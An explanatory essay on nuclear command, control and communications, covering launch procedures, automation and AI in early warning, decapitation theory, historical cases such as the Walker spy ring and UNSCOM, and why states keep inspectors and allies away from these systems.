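# Why nuclear states keep outsiders away from nuclear command and control, and how this limits agreements on automation

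## What nuclear command and control does, and who is kept out of it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and sends or withholds the order. Each of the nine states with nuclear weapons needs some form of NC3. American NC3 is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate that it comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising it between 2025 and 2034.

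Arms control has barely touched nuclear command and control. American and Russian inspectors have counted missiles at each other's bases, but no treaty has given them a comparable right to examine command posts or warning computers. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific* offers one explanation, which is that the systems are so opaque that nobody could verify compliance with a limit on them. This explanation is incomplete, because states choose to keep the systems opaque. They exclude everyone outside the small cleared group that runs NC3, including allies, legislators, civilian officials and commercial suppliers as well as rival states and international inspectors.

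### From sensor to launch order

Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, says the American system has four jobs: to detect and characterise an attack, bring the president and senior advisers into a conference, carry an authenticated order to the forces, and keep control of whatever forces survive. If the president wants to fire before the attack lands, the first three must be finished within the missile's flight time. The Congressional Research Service estimates this at around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half that from a submarine closer to the American coast.

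*Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020), by a former Minuteman launch officer turned scholar, gives a detailed timeline that assumes an attack by Russian land-based missiles alone.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into the conference |
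| 9–10 | A duty officer briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in flight; computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room formats and sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the weapons |
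| 22–27 | Silo-based missiles launch |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35–40 | Submarines launch their missiles |

At the warning stage, automated displays show the event and officers confirm it by voice with the sensor sites, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. The final assessment combines sensor data with a commander's judgement. The department wants two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. On Blair's timeline, though, the radar evidence arrives only after the president's briefing has begun.

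False alarms have reached senior officials in this chain. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes how Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was called at night and told that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when another call cancelled the alarm. A defective computer chip had caused it.

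The conference that follows a warning is only advisory. A US president has sole authority to order nuclear use, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. Blair writes that in exercises and some real alerts, none of the advisers joined the call in time, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces. The president then picks from prepared war plans, which take minutes to carry out, while a newly designed option takes hours or days.

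A launch order goes through two authentication checks. First, officers in the war room challenge the president, who answers with a code from a card called the "biscuit". Then the launch crews compare a code in the order with one in their own safe. If the two match, the crews assume that the president gave the order. They cannot confirm this directly, because the military, not the president, holds the codes they check.

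The last barrier is on the weapons themselves. A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a warhead from being armed until someone enters the right code. American PALs date from the 1960s, and the strategic forces got PALs or comparable locks later: bombers in 1970, silo-based missiles in 1977 and submarines in 1997. The launch order includes the unlock code. For a limited strike, it can include a code that unlocks only the missiles in the chosen plan, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains. As a further safeguard, two people must act together.

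These times are an expert's reconstruction, and they do not agree in every detail. Blair wrote in 2018 that as many as 400 silo-based missiles could be launched less than five minutes after the president's order, but his 2020 timeline has the last of them launching nearly ten minutes after it. The time for deliberation is more certain. Blair gives the president about six minutes, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say less than ten.

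A president has to act within that half-hour only to launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands. The United States gained this ability in the early 1970s, with satellites that could detect a missile within a minute of lift-off. The Soviet Union followed about a decade later. American planners wanted the option because they doubted that their command system could still give orders after a first strike. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, later described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

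Guidance issued in 2013 told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning but to keep it available. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, points out that a president may "ride out" an attack and respond later with the remaining forces. Defenders of the posture argue that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that no president would mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. The president does have both options, but it is less clear that a president with six minutes left would feel free to wait. By Blair's account, people who stand in for the president in exercises still complain that the process pushes them into deciding too early.

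### Always and never

Nuclear command and control must ensure that the weapons always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. Specialists call the measures that serve the first requirement positive control and those that serve the second negative control.

The demands conflict, as an example with invented figures shows. If one communications link delivers an order nine times in ten, adding a second, independent link raises the chance that at least one works to 99 in 100, but it also gives a forged order a second way in. If two officers must both consent, a rogue officer can no longer act alone, but if each independently responds nine times in ten, a genuine order gets through only 81 times in 100. Extra locks and signatures help with "never" but weaken "always", and spare channels and commanders do the reverse.

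Predelegation, giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, was the boldest American attempt to secure "always". Blair writes that every president from Eisenhower to Reagan kept some form of it so that an attack meant to kill the leadership could not prevent retaliation. The risk was that generals might launch a strike the president had not intended. President Clinton withdrew the arrangement around 1993. Launch on warning also reduces the risk that an attack could prevent retaliation, but it leaves less time to think.

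The US military measures the "always" side quite precisely. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained under freedom of information law. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit a weapon within the time limit. The results are secret. Hayes objects that planners leave out this probability and assume a valid order when they calculate the chance that a weapon will reach its target. Commanders may therefore overrate how well the system would work in a war.

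### Where automation sits now

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both automated parts of NC3, including parts of early warning, the planning behind launch orders, and missile targeting and guidance (Saltini, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, 2023). Both found that their warning systems produced false alarms, and kept people in place to check the alarms.

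Sensor processing is still the clearest case of automation. Software that follows fixed rules merges data from several command centres for early warning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the report of a workshop of 30 specialists. In planning, computers model how targets would respond to a blast, and missiles store preset wartime targets. Message handling follows fixed formats and checklists, and the launch order goes out over several channels at once. Once the crews send the launch signal, the missiles leave in a pre-programmed sequence and nobody can recall them.

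Newer methods such as machine learning will probably be used first in early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks, and Pentagon plans of September 2026 for a tool to connect satellite, radar and intelligence data. Dumbacher expects most current American upgrades to replace analogue equipment with digital, and AI to be used only in planning, intelligence and early warning. Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continues on AI to defend NC3 against cyberattacks. Saltini found that some Russian specialists have discussed using AI to transmit launch orders semi-automatically.

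Experts disagree about whether these systems already use AI. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop took it as settled that parts of NC3 do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly. Most of this disagreement is probably about definitions. The workshop counted rule-based programs of a kind that has existed for decades, while Shanahan is mostly concerned with systems that learn from data. A treaty banning "AI in NC3" would have to define AI before anyone could consider how to verify compliance.

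It is more useful to distinguish software that informs a decision from software that makes one. A program informs a decision when it produces an assessment that a person can question and reject, and makes the decision when its output sets off a launch that no person has the chance to refuse. The Soviet Perimeter system came closer to making the decision than any other publicly known system. In 2024, American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

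Meaningful human control requires a person with enough time and information to refuse. A president who has six minutes, and who sees only the tracks a program has kept and the options it has ranked, has only nominal control. The workshop's participants accordingly placed planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses, and maintenance among the safest. Shanahan worries that software used in ordinary intelligence work outside NC3 could influence a nuclear decision without the leader knowing.

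### Who stands outside

Rivals can count silos, locate large radars and watch submarines in port without the host's cooperation, using their own satellites and other remote sensors, which treaties call national technical means. These sensors cannot show who inherits the authority to launch if the capital is destroyed, or whether a computer program needs a person's consent before it acts. International inspectors could in principle look into such things, but the host has to assume that whatever they learn may reach a rival.

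Allies get closer to nuclear command and control than other outsiders do. Canadian officers serve in NORAD, the joint command that assesses attacks on North America, but they have no say in an American launch. The Department of Defense says only that the president "may consult" allies, depending on the crisis.

Legislators fund the system and see parts of it. Congress has required annual assessments of how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack, and in 2013 it created a council to oversee the leadership's communications. But its access has been strictly limited. In the mid-1980s Blair wrote a report on launch on warning for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confiscated it and refused Congress's demand to return it. Military planners also turned away senior civilian officials who wanted to check that the war plans matched the president's instructions.

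Suppliers are an unusual case because the state cannot do without them. For instance, Sierra Nevada Corporation won the contract in 2024 to build the next airborne command post. An engineer at such a firm may know one component better than any general but have little idea what it connects to.

Being cleared does not guarantee a full understanding of the system, either. General John Hyten, while he led STRATCOM, told Congress that he had never lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months. He added that he could not really explain why the system worked so well, because it had developed in so many different ways over 50 years.

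### What can be told safely

What an outsider might learn falls into roughly five kinds, and the danger differs from one to the next.

The locations of some command posts are already public. The Pentagon openly names its main command centre, as well as the STRATCOM headquarters in Nebraska and the aircraft that would take over if those sites were lost. A rival's satellites would find the fixed sites anyway. An aircraft's position at a given moment has to stay secret, because its survival depends on an attacker not knowing where it is.

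A state can safely publish that the president decides on nuclear use and that two people must act together, and doing so may reassure others. Publishing people's routines is not safe, because shift patterns and a leader's movements would help an attacker choose when to strike.

A state can also describe the order of steps in its procedures, as the United States does, while keeping secret the exact conditions under which authority passes to someone else. An attacker who knew those conditions would know what to imitate or prevent.

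A state can safely disclose that it uses codes, but it must keep their content completely secret. If a code leaks, the state can replace it more quickly than it could replace a bunker.

Software is the most awkward of the five. General statements about what a program does are harmless, but confirming that it never launches weapons on its own would require examining the program itself. That examination might also reveal flaws, and replacing the program could take years.

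This sorting works only for individual facts. When STRATCOM released its testing instruction, it withheld some unclassified passages, saying that together they would reveal classified relationships. Officials call this the "mosaic" theory. The theory is reasonable, but it also gives officials a reason to withhold almost anything.

Nuclear states differ widely in how much they disclose about command and control. The United States publishes the most, including the names of its command aircraft. Britain says that only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, and acknowledges the sealed letters of instruction that each prime minister writes for submarine commanders. France assigns the decision to its president but says much less about how the order is transmitted. Russia's published doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, also reserves the decision to the president, and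 it lists reliable data on a missile attack among the conditions for use. China publishes a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and places its forces under the Central Military Commission, but it discloses little about procedure. States disclose even less about automation. Saltini found official statements about possible uses of AI from the American, British, French and Chinese governments, but found only experts' writings for Russia.

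Pakistan set out its National Command Authority in a 2010 law but has published no full doctrine for using its nuclear weapons. India announced in 2003 that only a political council under the prime minister can authorise the use of its own. In the same announcement, India said it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation but did not indicate who was in them.

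## How knowledge of a command system helps an attacker

A nuclear arsenal may hold hundreds or thousands of weapons, but only a few people can order their use and only a few posts can send the order. An attacker trying to prevent retaliation by destroying the weapons would have to find nearly all of them. Killing the leaders, or cutting their links to the forces, before they could order retaliation might achieve the same result with far fewer warheads. Strategists call this decapitation. It is one kind of counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities.

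Knowledge helps an attacker more against a command system than against a missile silo. A silo is visible from space and relies mostly on concrete for protection. The safety of a command system depends largely on the attacker not knowing things such as where the leader is, who takes over if the leader dies, and which radio link will still work when the others have failed.

### The Cold War argument about decapitation

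Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that decapitation would require between 1 and 5 per cent of either superpower's arsenal, and thought that 1 per cent would probably be enough. For an arsenal of 10,000 warheads, that means 100 to 500. Such an attack would destroy the organisation that could use the remaining weapons coherently, even though many of those weapons would survive. Rocha (2024), in *Les systèmes de commandement, contrôle et communications nucléaires (NC3)*, still cites Steinbruner's 1981 article "Nuclear Decapitation" for the concept.

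Steinbruner worried chiefly about crises. In peacetime, military organisations give priority to preventing unauthorised use. If they kept the same procedures in a severe crisis, an enemy could defeat them by destroying the central authorities, so they shift towards making sure that orders get through. Commanders make part of this shift on their own, and nobody can foresee all its effects. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, the US Navy hunted Soviet submarines on a large scale, and the committee trying to manage the crisis did not know beforehand. Steinbruner also thought that leaders who believed war was unavoidable and their own command system was in danger would have a powerful reason to strike first.

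Blair had reached a similar view from his work as a missile launch officer. During the alert of October 1973, he was one of two officers in an underground launch capsule in Montana. That capsule and four backups controlled a squadron of 50 missiles, and he knew that none of the five could withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. An attacker could therefore aim at five capsules instead of 50 silos. He writes that war games always assumed command and communications would keep working.

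The system's main backup was a group of command planes code-named Looking Glass. From 1961 at least one was always in the air with a general on board, ready to take over if the command posts on the ground were lost. Blair later served as a support officer for the planes and learned of studies predicting that electromagnetic pulse, the burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion, would ruin their electronics within minutes. He concluded that a few dozen well-aimed warheads could have crippled American command at the time. The United States has since protected its command aircraft against electromagnetic pulse.

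In *Strategic command and control* (1985), Blair called for quick repairs to keep the command system from collapsing under a first strike, and for a long-term goal of delaying retaliation by at least 24 hours. A president would then not have to decide in six minutes, but could wait only if the command system survived the day. A summary of his book *The logic of accidental nuclear war* (1993) describes the Soviet command system as more tightly controlled than the American one but also substantially vulnerable.

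The Pentagon treated such findings as dangerous. The report for Congress that Weinberger confiscated was classified at the highest level, according to *Panic at the Pentagon*, a Los Angeles Times editorial of March 1986. Blair could no longer read his own work, and officials burned the copies. The newspaper objected that the Soviets already knew the conclusion, because Blair and others had published it in less detail. That objection is fair, but the report's additional detail could still have helped an attacker, because a Soviet planner who read that a few dozen warheads would be enough still had to work out where to aim them.

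The physicist Ashton Carter (1985), who became defense secretary thirty years later, was more measured in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*. He accepted that no single component could be made invulnerable, but thought the United States could still make disruption difficult, slow, costly and above all uncertain for an attacker. American military leaders had suggested that they might attack the Soviet leadership, and Carter asked who would then be available to help end the war. Advocates of decapitation tended to overlook this problem.

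Some American commanders still saw great value in such an attack. Peace Magazine's *Don't Count on NORAD's Computers* describes a memo by General Bruce Holloway, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, that the writer Daniel Ford obtained. Holloway called a first strike a tremendous advantage and considered it extraordinarily important to cripple Soviet command. This account of the memo is third-hand, so it is weak evidence of what American plans contained, but it does suggest that Soviet leaders had reason to take the danger seriously.

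Other specialists thought that the danger to the United States was overstated. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019), a former senior Pentagon official, cites a longer study by Carter for what he considers the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s, that the American system would deliver massive retaliation after a Soviet first strike. The retaliation might have been less coherent than planned, especially after a surprise attack, but Davis adds that Soviet leaders themselves gave little credence to the idea of such an attack.

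Steinbruner and Davis disagree partly because they ask different questions. Steinbruner asks whether a government could still direct its forces after an attack, and Davis asks whether the attacker would still suffer devastation. Predelegation may explain some of the remaining disagreement, since an attacker who killed the president would still have faced generals with authority to retaliate. Blair's doubts went further, and he reports that many insiders lost confidence that the United States could retaliate at all. None of the three could test his view without a nuclear war.

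Yet a government may change its behaviour without being certain that decapitation would work. Davis describes how advisers might have told a president in an extreme crisis that nobody could promise the command system would survive, so it would be safer to launch during the attack, or even before it. This fear led to launch on warning and predelegation during the Cold War, and some states have considered automation for the same reason. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that the greater danger now lies with the command systems of countries other than the United States, and with the risky steps those countries may take to protect them.

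### Four ways to turn knowledge into an attack

An outsider's knowledge of a command system could help an attacker find leaders and command posts, cut their links to the forces, deceive the warning sensors, or read and forge messages. A digital intrusion could serve any of these purposes.

**Finding leaders and posts.** A command post needs warning displays, communications equipment, codes and a trained staff, so leaders cannot improvise one wherever they take shelter. The United States considered deep bunkers, vehicles, ships and submarines before it came to rely particularly on aircraft. In 1985, Carter wrote, the Soviet Union could not target the president's command aircraft in flight, but the plane was quite vulnerable on its runway. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive within 10 minutes, and the crew needed several of those minutes to board, start the engines, taxi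 and take off.

The attacker already had the missile but did not know where the aircraft was, how quickly its crew could react, or whether the president could reach it. Similarly, an attacker that knows who would inherit the authority to launch, and where that person is, can add them to its list of targets. Otherwise, it cannot be sure that destroying the capital will prevent a launch order. Carter noted that American officials avoided public comment on how the government would continue in a nuclear war, and that the procedures were top secret.

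An attacker can cut a command system's links by destroying them, jamming them, or disrupting them with the effects of nuclear explosions. Carter expected radio antennas, telephone switching centres and the ground stations that control satellites to be targets in any major attack. Satellites of that period could fail if their ground stations stopped sending them routine instructions. The Pentagon was therefore planning satellites that could operate for longer without instructions, and control stations in trucks that would keep moving.

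Learning one small secret can make a command system much easier to jam. A jammer transmits noise to drown out the real signal. To resist it, the sender can spread a message over a wide range of frequencies and repeat it in a secret pattern. Suppose the message occupies only one-hundredth of the available range at any moment. A jammer who does not know the pattern has to fill the whole range with noise, while one who knows it can follow the message from frequency to frequency and needs only about a hundredth of the power.

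An attacker's ignorance of a command system can also be dangerous. Rocha points out that some nuclear states use the same satellites for conventional and nuclear messages. An opponent that attacked such a satellite to win a conventional battle might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. Declaring which satellites carry nuclear orders would help a cautious opponent avoid attacking them by mistake, but it would also show an aggressive opponent which ones to target.

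An attacker might try to deceive sensors to hide a real attack or make it look like a technical fault. A third party might try to simulate an attack. In the summer of 1980, a faulty component at NORAD's command post generated false warnings. The staff recognised the error because the numbers changed erratically and did not add up to a plausible attack, and because the world was calm. Carter thought the incident unimportant in itself, but warned that a less obvious malfunction in a tense period could cause more trouble.

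States therefore have reason to keep secret what their staff consider plausible. Someone who knew how officers or their software separate real attacks from errors would know what a convincing deception had to look like. The Pentagon's preference for two kinds of sensor also makes deception harder, because the deceiver has to produce consistent false readings on both. An inspector who examined a warning program to check its limits would learn a good deal about what it accepts and rejects.

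An attacker who intercepts messages can learn where forces are, what state of alert they are in and what their commanders expect. An attacker could also forge messages to send false instructions, although authentication checks make a launch order much harder to forge than a routine message.

### An invented example with 12 command posts

A calculation with invented figures shows why a modest gain in knowledge might frighten a government. Suppose a state has 12 command posts, any one of which can order retaliation, so an attacker has to destroy all 12 to prevent it. If the attacker has a 0.7 probability of finding and destroying each post, independently of the others, its chance of destroying them all is 0.7 to the power of 12, or about 1.4 per cent. On average, between three and four posts would survive.

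If inspection visits revealed enough to raise the chance of destroying each post from 0.7 to 0.95, the chance of destroying all 12 would be 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54 per cent. An increase of about a third in the chance of destroying any single post would make the attacker about 39 times as likely to destroy the whole set.

The calculation assumes that success against one post does not change the chance of success against another. Real posts would share weaknesses. They might use the same design or network, and a single stolen document might list them all. In the extreme case where they all survive or fall together, the attacker's chance of success is 70 per cent before the inspections and 95 per cent after them. A secret common to all the posts is therefore much more valuable than a secret about one. The assumption can also fail in the defender's favour, for example if the first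 explosion prompts staff at the remaining posts to move.

The defender can change the result by adding posts, making some of them mobile or building decoys.

| Invented case | Chance that the attacker destroys every real post |
|---|---|
| 12 fixed posts, 0.7 each | 1.4% |
| 12 fixed posts, 0.95 each | 54% |
| 24 fixed posts, 0.95 each | 29% |
| 11 fixed posts at 0.95 and one mobile post at 0.2 | 11% |
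| 10 fixed posts at 0.95 and two mobile posts at 0.2 | 2.4% |
| 12 fixed posts at 0.95 and four perfect decoys, with the attacker able to strike only 12 of the 16 sites | 0.03% |

Once the attacker knows the fixed posts well, building more of them is an expensive defence. If the attacker has a 0.95 chance of destroying each post, the defender would need 45 posts to bring the chance of losing them all below 10 per cent. Two mobile posts that are hard to find would reduce that chance further. The decoys in the table also reduce it greatly, but only because the attacker is short of weapons and has to guess which sites are real. The chance would return to 54 per cent if the attacker had weapons for all 16 sites, or if it learned from an inspector which four were empty. A visit that exposed a decoy could therefore be damaging even if it revealed nothing about a real post.

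The example overstates the defender's chances because it assumes that any post left standing can still command. A surviving post also needs someone with authority, valid codes and a working link to the forces. If each surviving post has only an even chance of meeting these conditions, the attacker's chance of success in the original case rises from 1.4 to about 14 per cent. Information about links can therefore be as valuable to an attacker as information about buildings.

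Carter used the same kind of multiplication to examine whether a nuclear war could be kept limited. He divided a limited Soviet attack, a limited American reply and a Soviet decision to stop into eight steps, and gave each step a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, a figure he called arbitrary. The war then ends as the strategists intend only 43 per cent of the time. A government trying to fight a controlled nuclear war has to succeed many times in a row, as does an attacker trying to silence every command post. A damaged command system may therefore still be able to retaliate long after it can no longer keep its retaliation limited.

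Even with a 54 per cent chance of success, an attacker faces a 46 per cent chance that at least one post survives to order nuclear retaliation, and few leaders would accept that risk in peacetime. In a crisis, though, a leader who already expected to be attacked would compare it with the risk of waiting. The defender would see that it had less than an even chance of being able to order retaliation, and might put its forces on hair-trigger alert even if its opponent did not intend to attack.

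### What the Walker spy ring gave away

The best-documented loss of secrets close to nuclear command came from an insider. In late 1967 John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell documents. By early January 1968 he had left a package of keys for the KW-7, a widely used cipher machine, at a hiding place in the Virginia countryside, according to the naval history site Station HYPO. A key is the secret setting that lets one machine read another's messages, and the Navy changed its keys regularly. The Soviets also needed the machine. Later in January, North Korea captured the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* with cipher equipment on board.

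The keys kept changing, so Walker had to keep supplying new ones. He recruited his brother, his son and a friend, the Navy radioman Jerry Whitworth. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, paid him about a million dollars over almost twenty years, according to FBI Studies (2015). His former wife, Barbara, telephoned the FBI's Boston office in November 1984, and agents arrested Walker the following May. Naval History's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010) calls the ring the biggest espionage leak in the Navy's history.

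Experts told the Los Angeles Times (1985) soon after the arrests that Walker and Whitworth had access to encoding machines and their keys, communications with American missile submarines, and reports on how attack submarines performed against Soviet vessels. Missile submarines are the part of the American nuclear force most likely to survive a first strike, so their communications are among the country's most sensitive. But Admiral James Watkins, the Navy's senior officer, thought the greatest potential damage was to anti-submarine warfare.

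In this case, the Soviets read messages but did not forge them. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* says they could decipher U.S. naval communications from 1967 to 1984, while a nearly identical article, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Ultra and the Walkers*, gives the end date as 1983. Both compare this with Britain's reading of German naval messages in the Second World War. The Germans and the Americans kept using their systems because they did not know their adversaries were reading their messages.

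The Walker ring did not, so far as is publicly known, give Moscow the means to order or block an American launch. The codes that authenticate a launch order are a separate secret from the keys that encrypt messages. Because no war came, nobody found out how much the Soviets could have done with what they had. The case shows that an opponent can exploit a leak for 17 years without being discovered. A state can change its codes in a day, but this is reassuring only if somebody notices the theft. The case also shows that keeping foreigners out is not enough, since Walker held all the clearances he needed.

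### UNSCOM and the strikes of December 1998

Governments that fear inspectors more than insiders usually point to Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and so no nuclear command system, but the inspectors wanted to enter the places where its leader lived and question the people who protected him. This is close to what an inspector of nuclear command would have to do.

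*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why UNSCOM inspectors could not investigate Iraq's weapons programmes without learning a good deal about Saddam Hussein's personal security, even if they had no interest in it. They had to inspect his palaces, which were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, but he also lived in them. They also needed to examine the sites and interview the staff of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam.

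The United States was trying to help Saddam's domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In recordings of Saddam's private meetings, which the Americans captured after 2003, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

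Senior American officials instead took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his own safety. The officials had some reason for suspicion, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, intending to resume them after sanctions ended, so by the time of the worst confrontations it was obstructing inspectors more to protect Saddam than to hide weapons.

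UNSCOM's way of working made the problem worse. The commission borrowed most of its experts from governments, which also gave it intelligence. The United States supplied a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. As Iraq became better at hiding material, UNSCOM began to intercept the communications of the units that moved it. Those units also protected Saddam, so the intercepts were useful to anyone who wanted to find him.

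On 15 December 1998, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had not cooperated fully. He withdrew his inspectors, and on 16 December the United States and Britain began four days of air and missile strikes, which they called Operation Desert Fox. The targets included missile factories and air defences, as well as command posts, palace buildings and sites belonging to the security services and guard units that protected Saddam.

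The following month, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's eavesdropping for its own purposes. Another report, in March 1999, said that American intelligence had hidden its own listening equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system, without the commission's knowledge, to spy on the Iraqi military. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM collect intelligence but said the purpose was disarmament. Butler denied knowingly letting anyone use the inspections for anything else. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in August 1998, accused Washington of taking over the operation.

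The public record firmly establishes that American intelligence had people inside the inspection effort, that UNSCOM ran an interception programme with help from national governments, and that the strikes hit organisations the programme had been listening to. The claim that intercepts or inspectors' notes were used to choose particular targets remains an allegation. The overlap between the organisations monitored and those struck makes the claim plausible but does not prove it, because the United States also had its own satellites, defectors and interception systems. Iraq separately alleged that Butler wrote his report to order, as a pretext for the bombing, and he rejected that too.

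Saddam survived the strikes, and Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return. No UN weapons inspectors worked in the country for nearly four years. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. With this change, the Council in effect conceded that Iraq's complaint had some substance. But the underlying difficulty remained, because even inspectors with no ties to any government would have had to go into Saddam's palaces.

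### Iran's accusations and the attacks on its leaders

Iran's dispute with the IAEA in 2025 looks similar, but the evidence is weaker. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors visit its declared nuclear sites to account for nuclear material, not to examine its military command. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to cooperate with inspectors. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

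Iranian officials accused the International Atomic Energy Agency of espionage, and of giving the attackers a pretext through a critical report by its director general, Rafael Grossi. Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents, and claimed that these showed the agency passing confidential information, including scientists' names, to Israel. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

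Grossi rejected the accusations. He said that the decision to attack was political and did not follow from the agency's report. He also said during the war that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that he was preparing the case for war, although it does not settle whether anybody leaked information.

Iran's espionage charge remains unproven. The attackers did not need inspectors to locate the main sites, since Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002 and the American, British and French leaders announced the existence of Fordow in 2009. Israel also had other sources on the scientists, including a large archive of nuclear documents that its agents stole from Tehran in 2018. Inspectors do learn things that satellites cannot show, such as the layout of underground halls and where material is stored. Such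 a leak could help an attacker, and an outsider cannot rule one out. The case therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a state can suspect inspectors after an attack whether or not they did anything wrong, and that the agency cannot easily prove its innocence.

The attacks on Iran's commanders are much better established. On 13 June 2025, Israeli strikes killed Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of staff of the armed forces; Hossein Salami, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards; and Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the Guards' missile and drone force. Four days later Israel killed Ali Shadmani, who had just replaced a general killed on the first day as head of Iran's wartime headquarters. Later press reports, citing officials, said Israel had located some leaders by tracking their bodyguards' mobile phones. If so, the most important knowledge was about the habits of the people around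 the leaders, and Israel didn't need inspectors to get it.

On 28 February 2026, at the start of a wider American and Israeli campaign, strikes on Tehran killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Senior clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him.

These attacks show that a capable opponent can find and kill a country's top leaders, even when they expect to be targets, but not that killing them prevents retaliation. Iran fired missiles at Israel on the evening of 13 June 2025, within a day of losing its most senior officers, and fired back again after Khamenei's death. Its missiles carried conventional warheads, and its forces may have needed less central direction than a nuclear force would. Still, an attacker considering a decapitation strike on a nuclear state would have to expect that some of that state's forces might also fire back, and being wrong even once would be disastrous.

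## Why digital weaknesses are hidden even from friends

An attacker who could quietly stop a launch order from reaching the missiles would not need to find the leaders or the command posts. The attack would probably exploit a software or network flaw that the owner had not noticed. Because a government cannot list such flaws, it cannot easily tell which parts of its system are safe to show. This is one reason states keep allies, legislators and even suppliers away from NC3 computers.

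### The cyber commitment problem

Most weapons lose value when an enemy learns about them, but nuclear weapons lose very little. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) base their argument in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* on this difference. An opponent that knows how many missiles a state has still cannot stop them all, and a single one can destroy a city. States can therefore display their arsenals without weakening them much. The Soviet Union, though secretive about almost everything else, drove missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let satellites photograph its bases. Display makes the threat credible. It also gives both sides a similar idea of the damage a war would cause. In this theory, wars often start when two governments expect different results from fighting.

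Cyber attacks depend on deception, and usually on a flaw that the victim could fix if it knew about it. Stuxnet, the program the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A software flaw that nobody else knows about can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it loses almost all its value once someone publishes it.

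An attacker with secret access to a rival's NC3 cannot use that access as a threat, because a threat detailed enough to be credible would reveal what the victim needs to repair, and a vague one would sound like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and compare it with Japan's position before Pearl Harbor. Japan could not threaten the attack in advance because the United States would have dispersed its fleet.

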